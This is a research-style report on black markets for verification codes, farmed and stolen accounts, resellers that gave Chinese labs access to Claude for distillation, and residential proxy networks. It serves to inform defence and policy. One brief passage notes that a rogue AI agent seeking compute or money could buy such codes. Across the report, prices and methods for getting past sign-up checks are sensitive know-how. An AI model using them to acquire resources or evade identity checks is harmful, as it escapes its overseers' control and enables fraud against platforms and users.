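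In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, an annual test of social media defences for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) also interpreted higher prices as partly a sign of stronger defences. Using the Cambridge data, they compared the lowest price on each platform in 2024 and 2025, which was always a few euro cents. It rose for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, fell for X and the Russian network VKontakte, and stayed the same for TikTok.

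A price can also be high because more people want accounts on that platform, or because vendors have fewer unused numbers left for it. Stronger defences should raise the price by making more attempts fail, whereas higher demand raises it without making the gate harder to pass. To tell which caused a rise, a platform would need to know its own rate of blocked sign-ups.

Besides social media, the list includes online banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. A rogue AI agent seeking computing power or somewhere to keep money would face phone checks at companies like these, and vendors advertise codes for those checks. The index doesn't cover the payment and identity checks that may follow.

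### How much is for sale

Vendors keep millions of verifications in stock for British, American, Brazilian and Canadian numbers. The platforms with the most verifications available include X, Uber, Discord, Amazon, Tinder and the games store Steam. In December 2025 vendors listed more than 1.7 million verifications for Malaysia.

These figures count verifications, not SIM cards, and one card can appear in the stock of hundreds of services. If every Malaysian number were on offer for all 500 services, 3,400 cards would produce a stock of 1.7 million. The real number of cards is probably higher, since many numbers have already been used for the popular services, but it could still be a small fraction of the listed stock.

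So the figure is of little use for estimating how many accounts someone could open on a single platform. That depends on the stock for one platform in one country, which may be small even when the national total is in the millions.

### Prices before elections

The researchers also tested whether political campaigns affect the market by tracking prices and stock for eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections, held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts. For platforms such as Facebook and Instagram, they found no link between prices and elections.

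Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to phone numbers that other users can see. Somebody posing as a local voter on these apps needs a local number, so buyers want numbers from the country holding the election. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing, so buyers can use accounts from whichever country is cheapest.

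The pattern fits this explanation well, but the index doesn't identify buyers. Other customers, such as scammers using the election as bait, could want local accounts at the same time. Dek notes that state agencies often have their own infrastructure, so some of the demand that worries governments would never reach these vendors, though he suspects the agencies outsource part of the work.

The price rises add only about $0.11 per Telegram account and $0.15 per WhatsApp account when applied to the global averages. A campaign buying 10,000 WhatsApp accounts would pay roughly $1,500 more, which is unlikely to stop anyone trying to sway a national election. The rises are more useful as a warning that somebody may be buying accounts.

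### What a listed price doesn't guarantee

If both providers in the researchers' Facebook trial charged the American average of $0.26 for every attempt, including failures, a working verification would cost $1.24 (0.26/0.21) from the provider with the 21% success rate. It would cost at most $0.29 (0.26/0.90) from the one that succeeded over 90% of the time.

The difference is less than a dollar for one account but about $9,500 for 10,000. Some vendors advertise high success rates to justify higher prices. Much of the gap between the two providers came from the difference between virtual and physical SIMs. An unusually low price may therefore mean only that platforms have learned to reject the numbers.

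Platforms may still suspend an account that was verified with a purchased code. In autumn 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought verifications and tried to create accounts automatically. They succeeded on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube, but Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately. WhatsApp told Reuters that it also screens users with "technical and behavioral signals", and code vendors do nothing to help accounts pass that screening.

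A customer may no longer have access to a number when a platform asks to verify it again. The service that Dong and colleagues investigated supplied each number only once per platform, so a customer couldn't get a second code for the same account. For this reason, they recommended that platforms verify numbers periodically. In the 2025 test, YouTube responded to the creation of several accounts by asking for additional phone verification.

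Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also bought fake likes, comments and followers from roughly 30,000 accounts. Five weeks later, they checked which of those accounts still existed. On average, the seven platforms had removed 50.4%, compared with 13% in 2024. VKontakte had removed 96% and X 82%, but Instagram had removed only 22% and TikTok 4%.

These rates can be used to roughly estimate L, the average life of an account in the effective-cost formula. If accounts disappear at a steady rate, L is 35 days divided by −ln(share surviving). For X, where 18% survived, that gives about 20 days. At the global average of $0.10 per verification, an X account would cost about half a cent a day with a 90% success rate and about 2.4 cents with a 21% rate.

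Those sums mix data from different tests and count only the phone code. The accounts in the NATO test had existed for an unknown time before anyone bought their services. They were also used for conspicuous bulk activity, so an account used more discreetly might last much longer. At TikTok's removal rate, the same method gives an average life of more than two years, which is far too long to infer from five weeks of data.

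Some buyers don't need the account to last. On 17 December 2018, Starbucks in China offered everyone who registered on its app a coupon for a free drink worth about $5 to $6. According to Dong and colleagues, a criminal group bought verification codes, opened more than 400,000 accounts within a day and sold the coupons online at a discount. The coupons had a total face value of at least $2 million. The group needed each account only until the coupon arrived, so closing the accounts a week later would not have reduced its profit.

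## Farmed and resold accounts

Someone who buys a finished account skips the sign-up, while a phone code covers only one step of it. The seller has already solved the CAPTCHA, confirmed an email address, entered the phone code and paid for the failed attempts. The buyer gets a username and password or, in some cases, only the right to send requests through an account the seller keeps.

A seller can also offer things that no code can supply, such as an account's age. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) explains that a platform may close a new account on weak early signs of misuse but require much stronger evidence against an old one, to avoid punishing ordinary users. An account may also come with a record that other people or the platform trust, such as followers, old posts or months of paid bills. In the effective-cost formula, age increases L, the life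 of the account, and a good record can also raise v, what the account earns each day.

### Bulk, aged, stolen and rented accounts

Software creates the cheapest accounts, thousands at a time. In 2012 and 2013 a Twitter account of this kind cost a few cents. Platforms tend to suspend bulk accounts together, because a platform that recognises a few can find the rest.

A seller can age bulk accounts at almost no cost by leaving them unused. One merchant in the Twitter study sold accounts with a median age of 323 days for 4 cents each, the median price across all sellers. Ageing an account by hand costs more, because somebody has to post, reply and collect contacts for weeks. Ten minutes of this work at $2 an hour (invented figures) would add 33 cents, about eight times the price of the account. The buyer's main risks are that the account's behaviour changes abruptly after the sale and that the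 seller has kept the password.

Software may now be able to do some of that manual work. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 dating-app personas over two weeks in April 2026. The studio used them to talk to at least 25,000 people. However, the personas were on the studio's own apps, so they didn't have to get past another company's defences, and the studio still hired people for video calls.

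A stolen account has a real history that the thief did not have to build. Its price depends on what it contains or can do, and it stops working when the owner or the platform notices. The same is true of a stolen API key, a code that lets software use a paid service at the owner's expense. Anthropic found that one extortion group had used a stolen Claude key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

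A rented account still belongs to the person who opened it, so its details are true. The rent has to cover the owner's risk of losing the account, and the arrangement fails if the owner backs out, rents it to someone else as well or reports the renter. Resellers of AI services similarly keep a pool of accounts and charge customers to use it. If a provider closes one, the reseller has to replace it, and the customer may not notice.

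### Hand-made accounts from freelance sites

Before the Twitter study, the best evidence on this trade came from freelance labour sites, where employers post jobs and workers bid for them. In *Understanding the role of outsourced labor in web service abuse*, Motoyama (2011) analysed activity on Freelancer.com from February 2004 to April 2011 and posted jobs to see what an employer would get.

He bought sets of email accounts from workers in India, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Britain and Canada. The worker in Canada filled an order for 5,000 accounts by pasting the same 508 repeatedly. An employer who paid without checking would have had a very low s, the share of purchases that work.

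Motoyama also paid workers to get 1,000 social network users per job to link to his test websites. Some pairs of workers delivered at least 100 of the same user accounts. This suggests that apparently competing workers drew on the same stock of accounts, so counting sellers probably overstates the number of producers.

Some employers on the site paid for each advertisement posted on Craigslist instead of buying accounts. Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had introduced phone checks for some categories in 2008, and the worker presumably had to handle both the account and the phone check.

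### Ten months of buying Twitter accounts

Thomas and colleagues got Twitter's permission before buying anything. They found 27 merchants. Ten ran web shops, five advertised on forums for online marketers and spammers, and twelve used freelance sites. From June 2012 to April 2013, the researchers ordered accounts roughly every two weeks, usually 1,000 at a time, from the merchants that proved reliable enough. Merchants filled 140 of the 144 orders. Including replacements for duplicates, the researchers received 121,027 accounts.

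Prices ranged from 1 to 20 cents per account. The collection cost about $5,000, slightly less according to SC Magazine and slightly more according to Krebs on Security (2013). Merchants delivered 70% of orders within a day and 90% within three days. Individual merchants rarely raised their prices, and never by more than 3 cents. The researchers attributed this to the lack of pressure on merchants.

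Many of the same merchants advertised accounts on other services. The researchers had no permission to buy those, so some of the offers in this table may have been scams.

| Account, 2012–2013 | Price each |
|---|---|
| Twitter | $0.01–$0.20, median $0.04 |
| Facebook, phone-verified | $0.45–$1.50 |
| Facebook, not phone-verified | $0.10 |
| Google, phone-verified | $0.03–$0.50 |
| Hotmail | $0.004–$0.03 |
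| Yahoo | $0.006–$0.015 |

A gate can raise the price of a finished account by more than it costs to pass the gate separately. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address averaged $47 per thousand, and those without averaged $30. The $17 difference is about three times what a thousand Hotmail addresses cost on one forum. Phone verification added at least $0.35 to the price of a Facebook account, while the phone code alone cost $0.10 to $0.25. Merchants who sold verified accounts may also have charged more for other reasons. Still, adding up the prices of a CAPTCHA, a mailbox and a phone code probably underestimates the price of an account that needs all of them.

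Part of the extra money pays for failed attempts. Twitter demanded a CAPTCHA when it saw several sign-ups from one internet address, and 92% of the merchants' attempts then failed. The researchers couldn't explain why the merchants failed so much more often than known solving software. The merchants kept trying, and buyers paid only for the accounts that got through. Larger merchants could often avoid the CAPTCHA because they had thousands of internet addresses to register from. The merchant with the most had about 22,000 on a single day.

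The median account was 31 days old when the researchers bought it, although some merchants made accounts to order and delivered them within a day. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed dormant. It suspended 57% of those from sellers on Fiverr, a freelance site, and 5% of those from web shops, which took more care to make accounts that Twitter could not link. These rates are of little use for estimating L for a spammer, whose accounts attract attention as soon as they start posting.

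Some merchants also cheated. Eight tried to sell a total of 3,317 duplicate accounts, and one tried to sell the same 1,000 accounts three times. The researchers left the passwords unchanged to see what would happen. Somebody logged in to 10% of the accounts, typically within three days, and 6% went on to post or form connections, which the researchers took to mean that the merchant had sold them again. Reselling was concentrated among a few merchants, four of whom resold nearly everything.

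### How Twitter found the accounts and how long the damage lasted

The researchers used the purchased accounts as labelled examples of each merchant's work. An account's name, username and email address often followed a fixed pattern. Automated sign-ups also skipped things that people do when they join, such as looking at the tutorial, and tended to complete the form within a characteristic time. The researchers combined these signals into a profile for each merchant, then compared the profiles with every Twitter account registered in the previous year.

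They found several million matches. Hand checks of 4,800 matching accounts put the method's precision, the share of matches that were really fraudulent, at 99.99%. It also recognised 95% of the accounts they had bought. In typical months the 27 merchants had registered 10–20% of all accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam, and at one peak the share reached 60%. Their estimated revenue from Twitter accounts was only $127,000 to $459,000 over a year, far less than spammers earned. (The paper puts the share of detected accounts already sold at 73% and the unsold share at 37%, so at least one of those is wrong.)

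The profiles of different merchants overlapped, as Motoyama's workers had. One merchant's accounts matched the patterns of nine other merchants. Several merchants also changed their patterns at about the same time, in October and again in January, so they may have shared software or bought from a common supplier.

Twitter then suspended the matching accounts, in growing batches so it could check for mistakes. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts appealed, and 93% of those appeals came from fraudulent accounts. This implies roughly 58 wrongly suspended users per million suspensions. The true number is probably higher, because some real users will not have appealed.

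The researchers immediately placed 16 new orders with the ten merchants they thought had the largest stockpiles. Of the 14,067 accounts they received, 90% were already suspended. One merchant wrote that "all of the stock got suspended", and a web shop posted a notice that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later, the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, and 54% were suspended on arrival.

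The merchants didn't raise their listed prices appreciably or take longer to deliver, but the cost of a working account rose sharply. At 4 cents per account with one in ten working, a buyer paid about 40 cents for each working account. After two weeks, 46% worked and the cost had fallen back to about 9 cents. Both figures assume that the merchants replaced no failed accounts. They may also overstate the damage to the market as a whole, because the researchers had picked the sellers with the most stock to lose.

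Aged accounts were harder to replace, because a merchant can make a new account in seconds but needs a month to make one that is a month old. Bulk suspension therefore did more lasting harm to sellers of aged stock than to those who made accounts to order. Thomas and colleagues concluded that Twitter had to catch accounts at registration to keep disrupting the merchants, and they were working with the company on this when the paper was published. They also warned that they had applied their method to past sign-ups, where merchants could no longer adapt to it.

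### How AI laboratories got accounts they couldn't open

The buyers in the Twitter study were mostly spammers with thin margins. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, described much richer customers. Distillation means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, and developers routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing it to Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

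Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the laboratories could not have signed up honestly. According to Anthropic, they got access through resellers, which spread customers' requests over large pools of accounts on Anthropic's service and on cloud platforms that offer Claude. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the laboratories' activity harder to detect.

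The reseller has to keep replacing accounts in a pool that size. If an account lasted 20 days on average (an invented figure), keeping 20,000 working would take 1,000 new accounts a day. The Twitter merchants of 2012 could fill an order for 1,000 accounts within a day, but an account with an AI provider may also need a phone number and a means of payment.

Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said fraudsters exploited most often. It also built tools to detect distillation and coordinated activity across accounts, shared technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers, and began working to make Claude's outputs less useful for training.

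Lawfare reports that Anthropic, in a letter to US lawmakers, accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories of secretly using Claude, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the figure it had given in February. Better detection could explain some of the increase. Anthropic also accused MiniMax of running its own reselling service through a shell company, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026).

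The campaigns differed greatly in how heavily they used each account. The last column of this table shows Anthropic's figures divided by the number of accounts and the number of days.

| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April–5 June | over 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 26 |
| Alibaba, peak day between May and July | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
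| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | about 300,000 | about 6 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | about 280 |

Moonshot's accounts appeared to be mostly in Singapore and Japan, and each was about as busy as an ordinary person's. At the peak, each of Alibaba's accounts sent a request every 100 seconds around the clock.

The number of accounts a buyer needs is the total traffic divided by what each account can handle before the provider intervenes. At Moonshot's rate, Alibaba's busiest day would have required over half a million accounts. At an invented price of $10 each, those would cost more than $5 million, compared with $35,000 for the 3,500 that Anthropic counted. A large company would hardly notice the smaller sum. An identity gate is therefore much more effective against this kind of buyer when the provider also limits how much each account can do, though the limit makes no difference to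 a buyer with modest needs.

### How good the evidence is

All of these counts come from Anthropic. The company attributed the February campaigns with "high confidence", using internet addresses, shared payment methods, data attached to requests and reports from industry partners. It said the request data in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. But Anthropic described this evidence without publishing it, so outsiders can't check the attribution or the number of accounts. "Fraudulent" is Anthropic's word, and the total could include accounts that real people opened for a reseller as well as accounts with invented owners.

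Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the laboratories it accuses and its February post argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China. Fortune (2026) covered the objection that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. That objection concerns whether the company is entitled to complain and has no bearing on whether the accounts existed.

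None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the February accusations. In April, a White House memo made a similar claim and mentioned "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

Other American companies reported similar activity. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, and Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* summarises a joint advisory of 8 September, in which the three US agencies named six Chinese companies and alleged account misuse and the use of relay services against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. This makes the basic story more likely to be true, but it is unclear how much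 of the agencies' evidence came from the companies themselves.

### Resellers' other customers

Resellers also serve much smaller buyers. Anthropic traced one account, opened with a randomly generated email address, to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The operator logged in through IP addresses that a banned account farm had also used. One customer used the relay for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The dating-app studio also got access to Claude through resellers.

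In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the relays it used. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was running its development work from ordinary consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Its customers never lost access, because they reached Claude through other companies' services.

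Neither Anthropic's February post nor these case studies give a reseller's price or say how long an account lasts on average, so outsiders can't calculate its effective cost. The cases show that a determined operator can replace its accounts in days, at least at one provider and if that provider's report is accurate.

According to Infobae, Anthropic said that Zhipu, one of the seven laboratories, first targeted the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but switched to the older Opus 4.6 after finding Fable's defences harder to beat. Zhipu still had working accounts, so the obstacle was apparently the protection around the model itself.

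## Residential proxies and the sale of home internet addresses

In 2012, the larger sellers of Twitter accounts avoided CAPTCHAs by registering accounts from thousands of internet addresses. Residential proxy providers rent out addresses in bulk. Each address belongs to a household, where a device relays the customer's traffic to the internet. The first providers appeared around 2014, according to TrendAI's *The Rise of Residential Proxies*.

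### Why websites trust a home address

A website can usually look up which company controls an IP address. Data-centre addresses come in large, known blocks, and few ordinary customers browse from a rented server, so a shop or bank loses little by refusing all of those addresses. It can't refuse all home addresses, because its real customers use them.

Home internet addresses are also hard to judge individually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) explains that internet providers regularly reassign them, households' habits vary widely, and a device relaying a stranger's traffic may carry its owner's at nearly the same time. Lists of bad addresses go out of date quickly. In the attack traffic analyzed in GreyNoise's *The Invisible Army*, 78% of residential addresses appeared in only one or two sessions.

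An address also suggests a location, which many fraud checks use. The network operator Lumen tracks botnets, which are groups of infected devices under common control. Its report *Symbiotic parasites* describes a card fraudster in Vietnam who had left a directory open to the internet. The directory held more than 2,000 stolen card records and folders for several proxy services. The fraudster preferred exit nodes in Texas when committing fraud there.

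### How a request reaches the website

The customer's computer sends a request to a gateway, a server that the proxy provider runs. Software on the exit node has already opened an encrypted connection to the gateway and keeps it open. The gateway passes the request down this connection, the exit node sends it on to the website, and the reply returns by the same route. The website receives the request from the exit node's IP address, and the customer can normally see only the gateway's address.

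Customers can usually choose the country or city of the exit node, according to *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). They can also keep the same exit node for several minutes, which provides the steady address needed to log in to an account, or change it with each request, so that they can copy thousands of pages from many addresses.

Providers screen exit nodes much as websites screen visitors. When Huang and colleagues tried to enrol cloud servers as exit nodes, all three services they studied rejected the addresses as non-residential. Two of the three accepted some rented servers in China that their sellers said were in residential networks.

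### What researchers found by joining the networks

Providers don't publish lists of their exit nodes, so researchers have to buy the service to see them. *Resident Evil* (Mi, Feng and colleagues, 2019) was the first large study. The researchers bought five services for a total of $2,800 and, between June and November 2017, sent 62 million requests through them to their own web servers. Each request carried a unique label, so the researchers could recognize it when it arrived and record the address it came from.

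The researchers collected 6.18 million proxy addresses in 238 countries and regions. A classifier they trained judged 95% of these to be residential. Only 2.2% were on any blacklist, and 90% relayed traffic for no more than about 14.5 minutes.

The researchers also probed the devices behind the addresses. About 12% responded, and 547,497 could be identified by type. Of these, 237,029 were devices such as routers, cameras and printers. Most of that group were routers or similar equipment, and a computer connected through them may have done the relaying. But the group also included some 13,000 webcams and 4,200 video recorders, whose owners are unlikely to have volunteered them. Only one of the five services, Luminati (now Bright Data), openly recruited members of the public.

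To learn what customers did with the proxies, Mi and colleagues relied on a security company's logs of suspicious programs that had relayed some of the researchers' test requests. That evidence is weaker, because the same programs could have generated traffic for other purposes.

Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by running exit nodes themselves. From June to December 2022 they enrolled machines in the United States and China with PacketStream, IPRoyal and Honeygain, three services that pay people to share their connections. They recorded 3.3 terabytes of traffic in 116 million connections. Over the same period they sent 58.5 million test requests as customers of PacketStream and IPRoyal and captured 2,122,255 addresses. Only 12% of those had appeared in any of three earlier collections. (Honeygain's background check kept the researchers out as customers.)

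Some of the traffic was plainly abusive. The exit nodes relayed 549,000 different spam messages to 2.29 million recipients. They also carried suspicious visits to 73 sensitive sites in China, including control systems for airports and water supplies, all through exit nodes in China. On one day, a single exit node relayed 78,405 connections to an AT&T login service.

But email was only about half a percent of the volume, and nearly all the rest was encrypted web traffic whose contents the researchers couldn't read. They considered much of it suspicious because IPRoyal charged $7 per gigabyte, while an ordinary privacy service with no traffic limit cost about $6 a month. The price difference is a good reason to think the customers wanted more than privacy, but it doesn't show whether they were fraudsters or companies collecting price data, since both need an address that websites accept.

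### Where the exit nodes come from

Some people knowingly sell their spare bandwidth. In the Huang study, PacketStream paid them $0.10 per gigabyte and IPRoyal $0.20. Honeygain's more complicated scheme offered, for example, $46 a month for sharing 5 gigabytes a day, or about $0.31 per gigabyte. Sellers don't choose what traffic passes through their connection and can't easily find out what it is. The connection also isn't always theirs to sell. Lumen notes that reselling bandwidth often breaks the internet company's terms, and that a phone running the software on a café's Wi-Fi makes the café's connection part of the proxy network.

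A second group takes part through apps. A proxy provider pays a developer to include its software development kit (SDK), a ready-made bundle of code, in a game or utility, which can turn each user's device into an exit node. Mi, Tang and colleagues, in *Your Phone is My Proxy* (2021), found SDKs from four providers in 963 Android apps with at least 300 million installations in total. From September 2019, developers could earn $500 a month per 10,000 active users, or five cents per user, up from $300 that June.

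The apps displayed consent notices, but people in the researchers' tests found the notices confusing. Another SDK relayed traffic without any notice. By October 2019, 87% of the 963 apps had disappeared from Google's app store.

Consent is still hard to establish. QuoIntelligence's *Residential Proxies Hide Inside Everyday Apps. Users Carry the Risk* (2026) examined Ludo Club, a dice game with more than 100 million installations that Bright Data lists as a partner. The game's terms let players become "peers" on Bright Data's network in exchange for virtual currency. QuoIntelligence saw no such offer on first opening the game in September 2026. Bright Data replied that the Android version doesn't contain its code and that iPhone users reach the choice through a setting or a prompt during play. QuoIntelligence had not verified this and did not claim that any device was enrolled. It objected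 more broadly that a word like "peer" doesn't tell players that strangers' traffic will use their home connection.

Owners of infected devices do not consent to their use as proxies. SocksEscort, a criminal service that police dismantled in 2026, ran on home and small-office routers. Its operators broke in through security flaws and sometimes replaced the router's built-in software with a version that blocked updates, which made the infection permanent, according to The Hacker News. Google alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that the Badbox 2.0 botnet had compromised more than 10 million devices running unofficial versions of Android, with some of the malware installed before sale. Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) reports that many no-name TV streaming boxes come with proxy software or require users to install it before the box will work.

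The last two routes can overlap. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that criminals who control a botnet can install an ordinary proxy SDK on every infected device and collect the developer's commission. One version of the software behind Aisuru, a botnet that had spread to at least 700,000 devices, was adapted for renting infected devices to proxy services. In such cases the SDK's consent screen doesn't protect the device's owner, because the criminal accepts it.

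Experts disagree about how much of the supply is used without the owners' consent. The Institute for Security and Technology writes that very few exit nodes carry malware and that most run seemingly normal software. Lumen tracks nearly 20 million addresses a day that it attributes to malicious botnets, and believes that almost none of the owners agreed to take part. The dispute is partly about whether a relay hidden in a working app counts as malware. Lumen's figure also covers only networks it had already classed as malicious, so it doesn't measure their share of the whole market.

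Taking part in a proxy network can expose the rest of a household's network. In 2017, three of the five services that Mi and colleagues tested let customers send requests to local addresses behind the exit node. The criminals behind a later botnet, Kimwolf, used the same kind of access in IPIDEA, a large Chinese-run proxy network, to infect other devices in people's homes.

### Why estimates of size differ

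Published sizes for one network can differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on the period over which addresses are counted. Layer3 Intel, a company that maps proxy networks, reports in *Measuring the NetNut takedown* that it routed about 2 million requests an hour through NetNut. It saw about 1.2 million addresses in a typical hour, 33 million over 30 days and 63.7 million over four months. A home whose address changes daily counts once in an hourly total and about 30 times in a monthly one.

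| Network | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IPIDEA | 6.1 million | Addresses "updated" daily, from its own advertising, January 2026 |
| IPIDEA | close to 10 million | Addresses per day in mid-2026, Lumen |
| NetNut | at least 2 million | Devices, Google, July 2026 |
| NetNut | nearly 1.5 million | Addresses per day from its main botnet, Popa, Lumen |
| NetNut | 33 million | Addresses in 30 days to July 2026, Layer3 Intel |
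| ASOCKS | 17 million | Addresses, Dutch police |
| ASOCKS | 100,000–200,000 | Average infected devices, Lumen |
| SocksEscort | 35,900 | Proxies advertised, December 2025 |
| SocksEscort | nearly 8,000 | Infected routers listed, February 2026 |

IPIDEA's advertised figure comes from The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts IPIDEA* (2026). Google's estimate for NetNut comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), which calls estimating the size of such networks "extremely challenging". The NetNut estimate is the only attempt in the table to count devices across a whole large network.

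Counting addresses can also underestimate the number of infected devices, because several devices in one home may share an address. Lumen's Chris Formosa told CyberScoop that there were many more infected devices than the nearly 60 million addresses his team could see.

Resold devices inflate some of the totals. The two ASOCKS estimates differ by a factor of about 100, perhaps because Lumen counted only the service's own botnet, while the police figure included addresses that ASOCKS bought from others or had used over a longer period.

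Estimates for the whole market are no more reliable. Spur, a proxy-tracking company, told Krebs on Security in October 2025 that it had seen 250 million residential proxy addresses in 90 days. A rival data company found nearly 79 million across six providers over the same length of time, according to iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*. Bright Data said Spur had greatly overstated the size of Bright Data's network, and Oxylabs, another of the largest providers, said its own pool had grown far more slowly than Spur claimed.

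### Reselling under other names

A seller of residential proxies doesn't need to control any devices. It can buy capacity from a larger network and resell it under its own brand at its own price, which the trade calls white-labelling. In 2017, for example, Mi and colleagues found that Proxies Online and Geosurf shared infrastructure, and that requests sent through IAPS Security left through Luminati's exit nodes.

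Large providers also resell access to one another's devices. According to Lumen, most have their own botnet and add devices from other people's, so a provider with 500,000 devices can offer customers 5 million. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the proxy-tracking company Synthient, told Krebs on Security that IPIDEA approached other providers with cheap wholesale offers and also ran many brands itself, including ABCProxy, LunaProxy and 922Proxy. In October 2025 Spur listed ABCProxy and IPIDEA as separate providers, with 9.3 million and 3.2 million addresses respectively.

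The same device can therefore appear in several networks because one company sells access to it under several brands, because a rival resells that access, or because the device runs several companies' software. Mi and colleagues found 26 Android apps that contained more than one proxy SDK.

IPinfo's *Why 79 Million Proxy IPs Don't Disappear After a Takedown* reports that 46% of residential proxy addresses are in more than one provider's pool. One address appeared in 101 pools, according to iTnews. Providers affiliated with IPIDEA shared 74–88% of their addresses with at least 11 other services, including 2Captcha, the CAPTCHA-solving service that the *C-FRAME* researchers had joined as workers.

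Layer3 Intel found that 39% of NetNut's addresses in its last month also appeared in Bright Data's pool, and argued that Bright Data therefore can't have consent for all its exit nodes. The overlap doesn't quite prove this, because an internet company may give the same address to two households in one month or share it among many customers at once, and one home may contain a device from each network. Layer3 Intel also sells proxy data and is openly hostile to Google's choice of targets. Even so, this much overlap is hard to explain if the two networks recruited their devices separately. Before the study, Bright Data told Krebs on Security that it reviews every supplier, that every household opts in, and that others have wrongly labelled addresses as its own.

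Reselling also weakens checks on customers, because someone rejected by one seller can reach the same devices through a less careful one. Spur acknowledges that Bright Data and Oxylabs require video calls with customers and forbid them to resell. But in 2017 IAPS Security did no background check and accepted bitcoin, while apparently selling access to the same exit nodes as Luminati.

### What proxies cost

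SocksEscort sold a fixed number of proxies by the month. In December 2025 it charged $15 for 30 proxies ($0.50 each) and $200 for 5,000 ($0.04 each). It advertised unlimited traffic with both packages.

Most commercial services charge by the gigabyte instead. Researchers recorded these list prices.

| Date | Service | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Proxies Online | $3, rising to $25 within six months |
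| About 2023 | PacketStream | $1 |
| February 2023 | IPRoyal | $0.80 |
| July 2023 | IPRoyal | $7 |

The figures are too few to show a trend. Two of the services raised prices about eight- or ninefold within months, but PacketStream remained cheap. Lumen now describes large providers as offering traffic at "extremely low prices" with further volume discounts. Brundage said in July 2026 that NetNut and IPIDEA had charged about the same per gigabyte, but gave no figure.

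Revenue at NetNut's owner, the Nasdaq-listed company Alarum Technologies, rose 28% to $40.7 million in 2025, led by AI products, according to Quartr's *Alarum Technologies (ALAR) Company Presentation summary*. This growth shows that demand was strong, but not that prices rose, since customers may have bought more traffic. Divided by Google's minimum of 2 million devices, the revenue comes to at most about $1.70 per device per month. That is a loose ceiling, because Alarum sells other products and may have had more devices, but it is far above the five cents that app developers received in 2019. Alarum disputed that NetNut was a botnet.

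Households that knowingly take part also receive a small share of what customers pay. PacketStream kept 90% of what it charged, before its costs. If IPRoyal still paid households $0.20 per gigabyte after it raised its list price, their share of that price fell from 25% to under 3%.

The amount a proxy adds to the cost of passing a gate depends on how much traffic the customer needs. Suppose a sign-up uses 5 megabytes (an invented figure). At $7 per gigabyte, the proxy adds 3.5 cents to p, the price of an identity, and at $1 it adds half a cent. At those rates, copying a terabyte of web pages would cost about $7,000 or $1,000. A large scraper therefore has good reason to compare prices, but for a fraudster opening one account, the smallest package on sale may cost more than the traffic used. SocksEscort's smallest package apparently cost $15, whether the customer needed 30 proxies or one.

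### Lawful customers and everyone else

Many customers have ordinary commercial reasons to make their traffic appear to come from a home. A retailer may want to see the prices a rival shows shoppers in another city, and an advertiser may want to check that its ads appear where it paid for them. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* also lists app testing and security research as uses.

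Collecting data for AI has become a major source of demand for residential proxies. As website owners put more content behind logins or apps and try to block automated visitors, data collectors use them to look like people. Spur's co-founder Riley Kilmer told Krebs on Security that AI had given a disreputable trade a "veneer of legitimacy". The legitimacy of the data collection itself is disputed. Reddit sued Oxylabs and other companies in October 2025, alleging that they disguised their scrapers as regular people to copy Reddit posts from Google's search results. Oxylabs replied that no company should claim to own public data that doesn't belong to it.

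QuoIntelligence describes most of the residential proxy market as legitimate, while Krebs on Security reports that customers used Popa's devices predominantly for abusive or intrusive traffic, including mass scraping. Neither gives a measured share of abusive use, and any estimate would depend heavily on how scraping was classified.

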